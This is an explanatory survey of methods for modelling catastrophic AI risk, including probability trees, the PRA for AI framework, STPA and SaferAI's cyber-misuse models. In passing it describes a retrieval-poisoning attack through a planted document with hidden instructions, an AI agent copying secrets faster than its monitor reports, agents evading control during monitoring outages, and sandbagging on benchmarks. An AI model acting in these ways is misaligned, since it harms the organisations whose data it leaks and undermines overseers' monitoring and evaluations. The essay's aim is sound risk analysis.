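In 2026 a group at AI Safety Camp, a part-time research programme, tried to build a tree that people with any view of AI risk could use (Herrington, Hindoian and colleagues, 2026, *We made a map of the doom debate*). They wanted it to work both for the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who puts the risk below 0.01 per cent, and for Roman Yampolskiy, who puts it above 99.99 per cent. Users of their website choose an outcome and a period, such as an existential catastrophe within 30 years, and enter their own probabilities.

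The tree first separates worlds in which AI makes the catastrophe more likely from worlds in which it does not. It then splits only the AI branch three more times, which gives five end points.

| End point | Examples |
|---|---|
| AI does not increase the danger | AI helps or makes no difference, and any catastrophe comes from nuclear war, a pandemic or a natural disaster |
| The danger comes from several AI systems | AI systems fight each other or act together against people, or countries panic about their rivals' AI |
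| It comes from one AI with no internal model of the catastrophe | A simple missile detector that controls nuclear retaliation |
| It comes from one AI that expects the catastrophe | A misaligned AI that accepts human extinction as the price of its goal |
| It comes from one AI that has such a model but does not expect the catastrophe | A capable and otherwise aligned AI makes a mistake |

For each end point, the user estimates how likely that kind of world is and how likely a catastrophe would be in it. The tree multiplies the two probabilities and then adds the products from all the end points, which is correct because the worlds do not overlap.

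A tree that divides worlds into "AI increases the danger" and "AI does not" covers every catastrophe, so it is complete in a way that Carlsmith's chain was not meant to be. But it doesn't help a user notice a particular cause. Human misuse has no branch of its own, and the group's examples place it according to how many AI systems are involved. A terrorist helped by one dominant AI would belong in a different part of the tree from one helped by several ordinary ones.

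The non-AI branch is also easy to misread, because it covers only worlds where AI does not increase the danger, not every catastrophe unrelated to AI. Suppose a user thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that AI increases the danger, and a 2 per cent chance of a catastrophe unrelated to AI in any world. The non-AI branch will show only 0.2 per cent. The other 1.8 percentage points belong in the worlds where AI does increase the danger, but the user may forget to include them there because every label in that part of the tree is about AI.

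Building the tree drew Herrington and colleagues' attention to a cause they had not thought much about, which was powerful, otherwise aligned AI systems making catastrophic mistakes. After working through the branches, they considered this significantly more likely than before. Their experience supports using such trees to search for initiating events, even for readers who doubt the probabilities.

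Some readers said that the tree left out what mattered most to them, including how hard alignment is, how quickly AI improves and whether governments agree to a strong treaty. They also thought the forecast did not depend on whether an AI has a model of the catastrophe. A project member replied that any structure meant for everyone will contain parts that some people find meaningless. The website can calculate how much the total would change if a user changed any estimate, but it cannot do this for a treaty, because the tree does not include one.

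One participant had a broader complaint about an earlier version of the tree, asking why the group had treated the outside world as an afterthought. That version began with "Dangerous AI occurs" and split into model capacity, which had about a dozen smaller nodes, and the external environment, which had only two.

The number of nodes on a subject doesn't determine how much weight a tree gives it. If all 12 capability nodes were necessary and each had a probability of 90 per cent, together they would multiply to 28 per cent, while two such nodes for the outside world would multiply to 81 per cent. A bigger problem is that the two outside-world nodes, "conducive human policy" and "sustained capacity for development", both appear to describe what AI needs in order to advance. War could only reduce the risk in such a tree, for example by destroying chip factories, because the tree doesn't include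 a war that leads someone to release a dangerous system.

The participant later built his own model, which starts from the conditions that make the world vulnerable. It multiplies three probabilities: that those conditions can change, that AI can change them, and that they worsen faster than people can correct them. The model treats misaligned AI, misuse and the combined effect of many ordinary systems alike, so it doesn't depend on a complete list of causes. But anyone estimating the third probability still has to imagine what might make the conditions worse, and will probably go back to listing causes.

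### War, competition and weak institutions

A tree can include an outside factor either as an initiating event or as a condition that changes the probability of steps in sequences started by other events.

Carlsmith treated competition and military conflict as conditions that affect his premises. A company in a race may spend less time on safety, and some actors in a military conflict may knowingly risk losing everything. He added that the number of actors matters, because the least cautious may deploy a system that the others would not. He noted that competition between drug companies has not produced a race to the bottom on safety, perhaps because of regulation and legal liability. His figures for the third and fourth premises allow for these pressures, but readers can't see by how much.

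A modeller could show the effect of war by using two versions of the chain, one with a major war and one without. Suppose a major war has a 20 per cent chance of happening and changes only the fourth and fifth premises. The figures below are invented, but they average out to Carlsmith's 65 and 40 per cent for those premises.

| | Premise 4 | Premise 5 | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| No major war (80%) | 60% | 35% | 4.1% |
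| Major war (20%) | 85% | 60% | 10.1% |
| Weighted average | 65% | 40% | 5.3% |

The total of 5.3 per cent is only slightly above Carlsmith's 5.1 per cent, so leaving war out as a separate condition barely affects the estimate. But the divided chain shows that preventing the war would reduce the risk to 4.1 per cent, which can't be worked out from the original chain.

War could also be an initiating event, because armies might use AI weapons that obey every order and still destroy civilisation. If 5 per cent of major wars ended that way, independently of any misaligned AI, the total risk would rise to 6.2 per cent. Preventing war would then remove 2.1 percentage points of risk, compared with 1.2 when war is only a condition.

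Weak institutions are harder to treat as an event because they have no clear starting date, but they can make several paths more likely at once. Suppose institutions are equally likely to be weak or strong, and that misalignment and misuse each have a 9 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe if institutions are weak and a 1 per cent chance if they are strong. Each path averages 5 per cent, and the total chance of catastrophe is 9.6 per cent, close to the 9.75 per cent for fully independent paths. Ensuring strong institutions would reduce the total by 7.6 percentage points, but a model with only the misalignment path would show a reduction of 4 points.

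Nielsen objects to the idea of a "probability of doom" because the outcome depends on what people choose to do, and he has heard people at AI companies use the term fatalistically. Separate estimates for a world with a treaty and a world without one would partly answer this objection by showing what a choice might change. The modeller would then have to remove the effect of a treaty from the other figures. If Carlsmith's 65 per cent for the fourth premise already includes some chance of an international agreement, adding a treaty branch without changing that figure would count the treaty twice and make the risk look too low.

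## The PRA for AI framework: searching for hazards by features of the system

Carlsmith's chain and the trees of the doom debate start from causes that people already worry about. To find other causes, a modeller can start from the AI system and ask what harm each of its features could lead to. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025), by Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues at the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment, proposes a framework for doing this with general-purpose AI, called PRA for AI. The framework comes with a spreadsheet workbook for developers, outside evaluators and regulators. The workbook was still an early test version when the paper appeared.

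Wisakanto and colleagues accept that nobody can list every way AI could cause harm. They want assessors to sample the possibilities systematically, and they prefer rough estimates for many kinds of danger to precise estimates for a few.

### Four categories of features

The framework's taxonomy has four broad categories, divided into 61 "aspects". PRA for AI's *A Taxonomy for More Comprehensive AI Hazard Identification* lists all of them.

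| Category | What it covers | Aspects | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | What the system can do | 32 | Deductive reasoning, autonomy, tool use |
| Domain knowledge | Expertise that could enable harm | 5 | Life sciences, software engineering |
| Affordances | Access, settings and surroundings that let the system act | 6 | Access control, release process, speed and scale |
| Impact domains | Where the harm ends up | 18 | People's bodies, public institutions, ecosystems |

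The affordances fill a gap in current practice. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reports that many AI companies' safety frameworks concentrate on what a model can do and how it tends to behave, and that they less systematically cover who can access the model and what it connects to.

In what Wisakanto and colleagues call bottleneck analysis, assessors imagine one aspect at the highest level plausible for the system while holding the others fixed, then repeat this for each aspect. For a reasoning capability, they might ask what level of reasoning would let the system deceive people strategically. For an impact domain such as a society's shared sense of what is true, they ask how weak it would have to become before existing AI could exploit it.

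For each capability, area of knowledge or affordance, assessors also consider two kinds of hazard. A competence hazard arises when the system succeeds at something people don't want, such as inventing a new scam. An incompetence hazard arises when it fails at something they do want, as when a system that helps run a nuclear plant misjudges cause and effect. The two can combine, since a system that plans very well but understands side effects poorly may carry out an unsafe plan efficiently. Wisakanto and colleagues expect competence hazards to cause more harm, and note that standard tests of accuracy and robustness mostly detect incompetence.

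Finally, assessors can look at aspects in pairs. For example, knowledge of cybersecurity is more dangerous in a system that also has privileged access to a network.

### From a planted document to a risk level

Assessors then trace a pathway between a feature of the system and a harm, working forward with event trees or backward with fault trees. For example, an assessor might start from mass manipulation of a society, work back to the detailed psychological modelling it would require, and then to the reasoning ability and knowledge of human behaviour needed for that modelling.

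One pathway in the paper involves a system that looks up documents before it answers. The relevant aspect is autonomous data management, because the system can add outside documents to its own library. The resulting hazard is that an attacker could plant a document with hidden instructions. The system takes in the document, later retrieves it during routine work, and follows the instructions to send confidential data to a stranger. The harm falls in the impact domain of individuals' privacy and security.

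"Propagation operators" describe how a risk spreads or changes between steps. Wisakanto and colleagues list 26 of them, including accumulation (small harms add up), correlation (many copies of a system make the same mistake) and adversarial exploitation (someone searches for inputs that make the system fail). The planted document is an example of adversarial exploitation. An assessor can also apply a different operator to a known pathway to find a new one. With correlation, for instance, the document might mislead every organisation that uses the same library.

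The paper's example doesn't include a probability or a severity. To complete it, suppose the system advises doctors in a chain of hospitals, and the planted document contains a false drug dose. Suppose also that, over a year, there is a one in ten chance that someone plants such a document, a one in five chance that the system then accepts it, and a one in ten chance that doctors then follow the advice for long enough to kill 30 patients. The chance of the whole sequence is 1/10 × 1/5 × 1/10, or one in 500.

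Assessors place each scenario in one of nine likelihood bands and one of six severity bands, so they don't have to defend exact numbers. A grid converts the pair into a risk level from 0 to 9. The table shows five of the likelihood bands, with severity measured in deaths.

| Chance during the period | 1+ | 20+ | 700+ | 40,000+ | 3.5 million+ | 500 million+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 or more | 4 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
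| 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 6 |

The hospital scenario has a risk level of 4. An assessor can use results from other tests as evidence for individual steps in the scenario. For example, if testers got past a safety filter in 30 per cent of attempts, that result would be partial evidence for the step where the filter fails.

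The likelihood scale has a gap between its second-lowest band, which ends at one in 100 million, and its lowest, which begins at one in a trillion. A one in a billion chance of killing 500 million people falls in neither band. An assessor would score it 6 if she rounded the likelihood up and 0 if she rounded it down.

### The report card takes the highest level

The workbook collects the results in a report card. The card shows the highest risk level of any scenario in each group of aspects and, at the top, the highest level in the whole assessment. It also sorts the scenarios by six kinds of social breakdown, such as failure of critical infrastructure or governance. A separate grid shows the number of scenarios in each combination of bands.

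Taking the highest level avoids the double counting that adding up probabilities could cause. Wisakanto and colleagues deliberately let their categories overlap, so two assessors may reach the same disaster from different aspects.

The disadvantage is that many moderate risks look no worse on the report card than one. Suppose assessors find 20 independent scenarios, each with a one in 50 chance of killing at least 700 people. Each is at risk level 6, so the report card shows 6. But the chance that at least one of them happens is 33 per cent, which would be level 7 if the assessors treated them as a single scenario. The result also depends on how finely they divide the scenarios. If they split one of the 20 into ten variants, each with a one in 500 chance, each variant is at level 5.

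Omitting a cause always lowers a total, but it lowers this headline figure only if the cause's risk level would have been higher than every level already on the report card. An assessor could leave out a dozen causes at level 6 without changing a headline of 7, but leaving out one at level 9 would make the headline much too low.

Wisakanto and colleagues partly offset this by being cautious elsewhere. When assessors disagree, they compare their reasoning, and the team then uses the highest remaining estimate. This guards against underestimating the scenarios on the list but has no effect on scenarios that nobody proposed.

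### Where misuse, sabotage and outside causes come in

Misuse appears mainly among the propagation operators. "Targeted misuse" means using the system for a specific malicious purpose, and "untargeted misuse" covers careless use or experiments that the developers did not plan for. "Malignment" means deliberately giving a system harmful goals, and "disalignment" means a third party removes its guardrails. The examples of hazards also include turning the system's expertise into a weapon.

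The framework has no operator or aspect for sabotage by insiders. An assessor could still identify such sabotage by thinking about access control, or treat an employee who trains a model to pursue harmful goals as malignment. But the definition of disalignment mentions only third parties, so an employee who removes a model's guardrails does not strictly fit it.

This gap could matter because assessors record the system's guardrails as background assumptions that apply to the whole assessment. Suppose a scenario that kills 700 people has a one in 5,000 chance of happening when the guardrails work, which puts it at level 4. If there is a one in 50 chance that an insider disables them, and a one in five chance that the scenario happens once they are disabled, its overall chance rises to about one in 240, which puts it at level 5. The same insider would raise the risk of every other scenario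 that those guardrails help prevent.

The framework covers external causes even less. Wisakanto and colleagues praise nuclear risk assessment for handling external hazards and several hazards at once, but they list no outage, war or supplier's error among their aspects or operators. The nearest operator is "compounding", which covers harm that appears only when some other problem occurs. The severity table includes war, but as a consequence of AI rather than a cause of its failure.

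| Cause | Where it can enter |
|---|---|
| People misuse the system | Operators for targeted and untargeted misuse, and some example hazards |
| Outsiders remove its safeguards | The disalignment operator |
| Insiders sabotage it | Not named, though access control or malignment may prompt the idea |
| The AI system undermines its safeguards | The misalignment operator, and example hazards such as bypassing security controls |
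| An outage, war or supplier's error | Not named, though compounding may prompt the idea |

The list of operators has its own entries for misuse, but assessors don't have to go through that list in the protocol that Wisakanto and colleagues recommend for a standard assessment. They consider pairs of aspects, and may still think of misuse when they imagine how someone could exploit a capability. PRA for AI's *Characteristics of Increasingly General-Purpose AI Risk* describes malicious users and theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), so the project is clearly meant to cover attacks.

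### A formula that contains the word "misused"

Readers could easily get the opposite impression, that the framework counts nothing except misuse. To show how assessors can divide a scenario into steps, the paper gives this formula:

P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(capability misused | exists) × P(harm occurs | misused)

The vertical bar means "given that". Wisakanto and colleagues present this formula only as a simplified example. If it applied to every hazard, an accident in which nobody misused the system would have a probability of zero, yet they discuss unintended harm at length elsewhere. Half of the competence and incompetence analysis concerns failures, and the operators include malfunction, misalignment and the slow accumulation of biased decisions.

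An assessor who used the formula as a general rule would still seriously underestimate the risk of harm, because the formula leaves out accidents. Suppose a dangerous capability has a 90 per cent chance of existing, a 10 per cent chance of being misused if it exists, and a 20 per cent chance of causing harm if it is misused. The formula gives 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 1.8 per cent. If the capability also has a 5 per cent chance of causing the same harm by accident when nobody misuses it, that adds 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.05, or about 4 per cent, for a total of nearly 6 per cent.

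The correct figure is more than three times the first one, but both are between 1 and 10 per cent, so they fall in the same likelihood band. When bands are this wide, an omission of this size can leave the risk level unchanged, which makes the risk level more robust than the probability behind it. This doesn't hold when the first figure is near the top of a band, or when the missing cause is much more likely than the one the assessor counted.

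### Chin's seven dimensions

A different scheme makes intent one of its main questions. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, describes six risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) attacks, cyber attacks, sudden loss of control, gradual loss of control, environmental risk and geopolitical risk. Chin characterises each one along seven dimensions:

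- **Intent:** whether someone means to cause the harm
- **Competency:** whether the harm comes from a capability or a failure
- **Entity:** whether humans, AI systems or both are responsible
- **Polarity:** whether one agent is involved or several
- **Linearity:** whether causes follow one another in a chain or interact
- **Reach:** whether the harm spreads beyond the people involved
- **Order:** whether the harm is direct or a consequence of an earlier effect

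Chin takes the competency dimension and the term "risk pathway modeling" from Wisakanto and colleagues. Chin classifies the CBRN risk as intentional, competent and human, with a single agent and a linear pathway. In that pathway, a model has dangerous knowledge, someone uses it to make and release a weapon, and people die. Chin also labels this risk first-order and "internalized", which means the harm mostly stays with those directly involved, though this second label seems odd for a weapon that could kill many bystanders.

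The intent dimension helps modellers who worry about omitting causes, because they must classify every risk by intent. Chin also links intent to remedies, pairing intentional harm with measures such as checking customers' identities, and unintentional harm with studying the causes of past incidents.

But the scheme describes risks that a modeller has already chosen. Chin selected six that researchers commonly discuss, including the three that AI companies usually test for. The dimensions could also be used to search for other risks. For example, changing "intentional" to "unintentional" in the CBRN profile suggests a laboratory accident with a pathogen that scientists designed with AI for legitimate research. The seven dimensions allow 192 combinations, so such a search could find many more risks than these six.

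Chin's scheme doesn't distinguish misuse from sabotage. A customer who uses a model to plan an attack and an employee who corrupts the model both count as human and intentional causes, although they defeat different barriers. The scheme also lacks a dimension for external causes. Chin's literature review includes an earlier classification that sorts dangers by whether the cause is internal or external, but Chin did not include this distinction among the seven dimensions.

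### Too many scenarios and no count of the missing ones

One objection to PRA for AI is that its categories produce far more scenarios than anyone can assess. The 61 aspects form 1,830 pairs and 35,990 groups of three. There are 523,224 possible pathways from one of the 43 capabilities, knowledge areas and affordances through two operators to one of the 18 impact domains. A full-time assessor who spent ten minutes on each pathway would need almost 50 years.

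Wisakanto and colleagues did not intend assessors to examine every pathway. Their quickest protocols cover only the ten groups of aspects, while the most thorough cover each aspect individually. Within each aspect, assessors choose which pathways to analyse based on their first impression of how severe the harm would be, drawing on prominent threat models in the literature. For combinations of three or more aspects, Wisakanto and colleagues recommend considering known and imagined threats rather than searching systematically.

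Choosing pathways by their resemblance to famous threats is a sensible way to save time, but it brings back much of what the taxonomy was meant to avoid, because assessors will tend to find versions of those threats under several headings. Any method that generates more scenarios than its users can assess has this problem. For example, the cyber risk models of the research group SaferAI cover a few scenarios out of hundreds.

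Koessler and Schuett raised a related concern in their 2023 review of risk techniques that companies developing artificial general intelligence could borrow from other industries. According to Ziosi and colleagues, the review recommended taxonomies to reduce blind spots, but warned that they take a long time to build and can seem more complete than they are when based on little data. PRA for AI similarly acknowledges that ready-made categories and examples may narrow assessors' thinking.

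There is little evidence yet of how well the taxonomy works. Specialists who reviewed the framework liked its two-way tracing of causes and its rules for recording uncertainty. But the 2025 paper contains no full assessment of a real AI system, and no comparison of the hazards that teams find with and without the taxonomy. In the paper's comparison of methods, the developers themselves rate PRA "high" for covering threats to society and "low" for enforcing objectivity.

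A trial with two teams could give a rough idea of how many hazards assessors miss. Suppose one team finds 40 hazards in a system, another independently finds 50, and 20 appear on both lists. The second team has found half of the first team's hazards. If it also found half of all the hazards, the total is about 100. The two lists together contain 70, so about 30 are missing. Biologists use the same reasoning to estimate animal populations. The estimate would be too low if both teams worked from the same taxonomy and missed the same hazards because of it.

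Ziosi and colleagues, writing in April 2026, still regard unknown risks as an open problem. They ask how risk identification can account for complex interactions and unknown risks that existing techniques capture poorly, and how it can include events with no precedent. They classify both questions as challenges to traditional risk management itself, rather than as failures by companies to apply good methods. Databases of AI incidents are only a partial answer because they depend largely on voluntary reports, and the most publicized incidents may not be the most likely or the most serious.

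Wisakanto and colleagues likewise say their framework cannot fully deal with unknown dangers, and they recommend leaving an ample buffer in the estimated risk. But the report card has no line for that buffer, and nothing like the "other" category that Kaplan and Garrick proposed. Its headline level describes the worst scenario the assessors thought of.

### STPA and harm without a broken part

Another objection to event trees and fault trees in general is that they represent failing parts well, but harm can also come from parts that work as designed and interact badly. Chin cites the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", which holds that such interactions make accidents unavoidable in complex, tightly connected systems. For these risks, Chin suggests Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which the engineer Nancy Leveson developed.

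STPA treats safety as a problem of control. Analysts first decide which losses they want to prevent and which states of the system could lead to them. They then draw a diagram showing who or what controls each part of the system, including the commands sent and the information returned. For each command, they consider four ways it could be unsafe: the controller doesn't give it when it is needed, gives it when it does harm, gives it at the wrong time, or applies it for too long or too short a time. Finally, they work out how each unsafe command could come about.

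Suppose an AI agent writes software inside a company, a monitoring program checks its actions, and an engineer can pause it. The loss to prevent is the theft of company secrets. The command is "pause", and the four questions give these results:

| Unsafe control action | Example |
|---|---|
| Not given when needed | The agent sends out secrets and nobody pauses it |
| Given when it does harm | The pause interrupts a security update and leaves a server exposed |
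| Given at the wrong time | The pause comes after the secrets have left |
| Stopped too soon | The engineer restarts the agent before anyone has fixed the fault |

The analyst asks why the engineer might pause the agent too late. Perhaps the monitor sends reports every ten minutes, as its designers intended, but the agent can copy the files in two. The monitor correctly flags the theft, and the engineer responds as soon as the report arrives. An event tree with branches for "monitor fails" and "engineer fails" would record no failure at either branch, even though the agent has stolen the secrets.

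The same question can reveal sabotage and external causes. The report might be late because an insider changed the schedule, a supplier's network was down, or the agent interfered with the monitor. All three disrupt the information that the engineer relies on, so an analyst can find the weakness without first thinking of every possible cause. But if the diagram leaves out a connection, such as the one to the supplier's network, the analyst is unlikely to ask what happens when it fails.

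Simon Mylius tested the method on a similar case in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025). He started with an existing sketch of a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough. The system was an AI agent that works inside an AI company and might leak sensitive data. He listed unsafe control actions and traced how some of them could come about. He concluded that STPA can identify causes that less structured methods may miss. This supports using STPA to check an existing list of hazards, but one application cannot show what share of the hazards STPA finds.

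STPA also produces no probabilities. An assessor could enter the late pause in the PRA for AI workbook like any other scenario, with an estimated likelihood and severity. To estimate the likelihood, she would need to know how often the agent tries to copy secrets and how often it can finish within ten minutes, and the control diagram contains neither figure.

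## SaferAI's cyber risk models: choosing a few scenarios from hundreds

The research group SaferAI took almost the opposite approach to PRA for AI. It models a few scenarios and puts a number on every step of each one. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, thought that PRA for AI leaves assessors with a "potentially overwhelming choice of scenarios". Their own method has six steps:

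1. Choose the scenarios.
2. Break each scenario into factors that an expert can estimate.
3. Estimate each factor for attackers who get no real help from AI, which gives the baseline.
4. Choose a test of AI capability that is relevant to each factor.
5. Ask experts what each factor would be if attackers had an AI system with a given test score.
6. Combine the estimates in a computer simulation.

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied the method to cyber attacks. Each of their models multiplies four factors:

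yearly damage = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

The first two factors together give the frequency of the initiating event, which is an attempted attack. An attempt succeeds only if every step succeeds, so the third factor is the product of the steps' probabilities of success. Experts estimate each probability assuming that the previous step worked. Because the factors are separate, a modeller can distinguish an AI system that attracts new criminals from one that makes existing criminals faster or more skilful.

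### Where the numbers come from

The SaferAI team set the baselines using case studies and reports from governments, the police and security companies, mostly from before criminals widely adopted AI. An outside expert reviewed each baseline. To test one reviewer, the team falsified three of the 12 probabilities they sent him, along with the reasons for them, and he objected to all three. This test gives some reassurance about the figures inside a model, but it did not cover the choice of scenarios.

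To measure AI capability, the team used two benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. Cybench has 40 security puzzles, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws. The team ranked each benchmark's tasks by difficulty and picked five. They then asked experts to imagine that attackers had an AI system that reliably solves every task up to a certain one and usually fails at anything harder. The experts were asked to estimate how many attackers there would be, or how often a given step would succeed.

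The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. For each question, each expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between them. The experts discussed their answers in an online workshop and then estimated again. A single scenario required 50 sets of estimates from each expert, which took weeks or months, so the nine experts worked on only one of the nine models.

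For the other eight, the team used simulated experts. To create them, the team gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, an AI model, five professional profiles and asked it the same kinds of questions. On the scenario that both groups estimated, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6 per cent of the human ones on average. The simulated experts' estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were often lower, by up to 70 per cent. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their totals for the other scenarios may therefore be too low.

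The last step is a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation many times with randomly drawn inputs. In each run, the computer picks one expert, draws a value for every factor from that expert's range, and multiplies the values. It uses one expert at a time because someone who expects many attackers may also expect them to succeed often. If it mixed the experts' answers, high and low values would cancel out and the range of results would be too narrow.

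### Ransomware against small firms

The human experts worked on the ransomware scenario, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment. In this scenario, groups of about ten people attack firms with 75 to 250 employees. To estimate the number of such groups, the team started by assuming that eight large ransomware suppliers had about 700 affiliates, the groups that carry out attacks with a supplier's software. About 200 of these were the right size, and 80 of those attacked firms of this size. Counting only those that used one form of extortion left 32, and then counting only those that used one way of breaking in left about ten.

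The baseline therefore has ten groups, with a range from 1 to 40. The team found that a group of ten people could realistically manage about 150 attempts a year, while records of past attacks suggested 350. They settled on 200 per group, with a range from 75 to 500. Multiplying the central figures gives 2,000 attempts a year. The total could be as low as 75 or as high as 20,000, although a simulation rarely draws the two lowest or two highest figures together.

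Invented values for the other two factors show how the calculation works. If 2 per cent of attempts succeed and each success causes $500,000 in damage, the baseline damage is $20 million a year. Now suppose AI raises the number of groups to 15, attempts to 250, the chance of success to 3 per cent and the damage per success to $600,000. No factor has risen by more than half, but the yearly damage has more than tripled, to $67.5 million.

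The team calculated the real increase for the best AI systems of October 2025 and for a hypothetical system that solves all the benchmark tasks. In both cases, the human experts expected much larger increases in total damage than the simulated experts did, and the difference could be more than tenfold. A few very high values pulled the mean of the human estimates above the range that contained the middle half of the results. Murray and colleagues call the results illustrative and advise against basing decisions on the exact figures.

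Even these ranges probably understate the worst cases, because the experts estimated average damage, and it is hard to account for rare disasters when estimating an average by intuition. If one successful attack in 1,000 spread through a supplier and cost $1 billion, it would add $1 million to the average damage per successful attack. That would triple the damage figure in the invented example, but an expert picturing a typical victim could easily miss it.

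### From 560 combinations to nine models

A scenario combines an attacker, a target and a type of attack. Murray and colleagues rank attackers on a five-level scale, from hobbyists to the most capable states. They take targets from official lists of critical infrastructure and types of attack from a study of real incidents. Together, these give 560 combinations, far too many to model when a single scenario can take an expert a month of part-time work.

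To narrow the list, the team favoured scenarios that had been common in the past, removed unrealistic ones and near duplicates, and kept only those where they expected AI to help noticeably. They also revised the list several times with four cybersecurity experts. The nine remaining scenarios are below, with the estimated effect of the best AI systems of October 2025.

| Attacker | Attack | Estimated damage with AI |
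|---|---|---|
| Amateur | Payment fraud against smaller firms | Higher, with the largest increase |
| Very small gang | Data theft and extortion | Higher |
| Very small gang | Theft of login details for sale | Higher |
| Crime group | Disruption of online services | Higher |
| Crime group | Ransomware against small firms | Higher |
| Crime group | Ransomware against large firms | Lower |
| State-level group | Sabotage of a regional electricity company | Higher |
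| State-level group | Sabotage of a major electricity company | Higher |
| Top state unit | Espionage against a weapons maker | Lower |

The two decreases are doubtful. The simulated experts argued that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers, but they also gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline, which lowers the mean even if nothing about the attack has changed.

All nine initiating events are deliberate acts by people who use AI against somebody else. The list excludes attacks on an AI developer's safeguards, outages, suppliers' errors, and AI systems acting on their own. That scope is reasonable for a study of misuse, but it means these models quantify only one class of the causes in PRA for AI's much longer list.

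Neither paper claims that the nine results add up to the total risk. Murray and colleagues say that decision-makers would ideally have an estimate of total risk, but that credible estimates needed so much detail that the team had to give up breadth. For example, the ransomware model includes only ten groups, one in 70 of the affiliates the team started with.

The harm counted in the nine scenarios can also overlap with harm from other kinds of cybercrime. The model of the gang that steals login details includes damage from later ransomware attacks, because most of the gang's harm comes through the people who buy those details. If SaferAI added a tenth model for ransomware groups that buy login details, the total for all ten would count that damage twice.

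Choosing scenarios where AI helps can also exaggerate its effect. Suppose the modelled scenarios cause a tenth of all cyber damage, and AI doubles that tenth but has no effect on the rest. Total damage then rises by 10 per cent, but a reader who took the nine scenarios as typical would expect it to double.

The models also make no allowance for routes that nobody has modelled. When several routes lead to the same step, modellers often add a "leak" term for the chance that the step succeeds some other way. This is a small version of Kaplan and Garrick's "other" category. Murray and colleagues set it to zero for simplicity and say they do not claim to have included every route. If attackers have two independent ways to complete a step, with chances of 10 and 20 per cent, the step succeeds 28 per cent of the time. A leak of 5 per cent would raise that to about 32 per cent.

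The team partly compensated by not splitting some steps into named methods. An expert who estimates how often a state's hackers get into a network can then draw on cases where nobody knows how the hackers got in, which a split by method would exclude.

### Attacks that AI makes possible for the first time

Selecting scenarios by their history favours events that happened before attackers had AI. Murray and colleagues acknowledge this bias and give the example of an AI agent that attacks self-driving cars with a new kind of self-spreading program, where the attacker, the target and the type of attack are all new. The method allows for some novelty when choosing scenarios, but the cyber report's four rules do not mention novelty.

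The rule against unrealistic scenarios has a similar effect. The team excluded attacks on critical infrastructure by hobbyists because hobbyists are generally unable to carry them out. This leaves out whether AI would make them able to, which is one of the most important things a model of uplift could estimate. The team did build two pairs of models to see whether AI helps attackers move from small targets to larger ones, and found no clear sign of this for ransomware and some sign of it for electricity companies. But in both pairs, the attackers were already capable of serious attacks.

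The cyber report gives most of its results as multiples of the baseline, which doesn't work for a new kind of attack because its baseline is zero. Murray and colleagues use the example of unskilled hackers attacking the control systems of a uranium plant, which none would attempt without AI. Suppose AI leads five of them to try twice a year, with a 1 per cent chance of causing $1 billion of damage each time. The expected damage is $100 million a year, five times the invented baseline for ransomware, but there are no past attacks to check any of these figures against.

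Murray and colleagues defend their selection by arguing that the models look only 12 months ahead and that new kinds of attack will probably be a small part of the risk in that time. This is plausible for the number of attacks but less convincing for the damage, since one successful new attack on an unprepared target could do more damage than many ordinary ones. The assumption also gets weaker the faster AI improves.

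### Why loss of control has no baseline

Every loss-of-control scenario is new in this sense. Without AI systems, people cannot lose control of one, so the baseline is zero and the entire risk comes from AI. This also means that errors cannot cancel out as they can in the ransomware model. If that model has twice as many groups as it should, both with and without AI, the error disappears when the team divides one result by the other. A loss-of-control estimate cannot be divided by a baseline of zero, so the same error would double it.

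Murray and colleagues believe that their method can still cover loss of control, because such a scenario also has an actor, a series of steps and measurable harm. They have tested it in depth only on cyber attacks. In a model of loss of control, the actor would be an AI system, so the number of criminals and their attempts would no longer give the frequency of initiating events. The modeller would need to estimate how often each of these happens:

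- an AI system begins to act against its instructions, during training, testing or use
- an insider or outsider gives a system harmful goals or removes its limits
- a thief runs a stolen copy where the developer cannot monitor it
- an outage, a war or a supplier's error disables the monitoring while systems are running

The last item can matter even if it is rare. Suppose a company's AI agents try to evade control ten times a year, and monitoring misses one attempt in 1,000. That gives an average of 0.01 escapes a year. If monitoring is also down for one day a year, and half of the attempts on that day succeed, the outage adds about 0.014, more than the rest of the year. This holds even if the agents don't time their attempts for the outage.

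An AI system could also distort the risk model itself. The estimates depend on benchmark scores, which are too low if testers fail to bring out a system's full ability or if the system deliberately underperforms (sandbagging). Murray and colleagues call this a massive common cause of underestimation because it would affect every scenario at once, and they expect it would matter more than any other factor if a model included it. Their current models assume the scores are accurate. Suppose a system's scores imply damage of $30 million a year, but there is a 10 per cent chance that it is hiding abilities that would raise the damage to $300 million. The expected damage is then $57 million, nearly twice the reported figure.

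### Estimates that work as lower bounds

For their 2026 paper, Jackson and colleagues held a workshop with 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance. They reported that many current methods may produce only lower bounds on risk, because the scenarios they include may be a fraction of the total. There are no agreed criteria for when a set of scenarios is large enough, even for cyber attacks, which have good classifications. Malcolm Murray, the lead author of both SaferAI papers, also co-wrote the workshop paper, so he is partly judging his own method.

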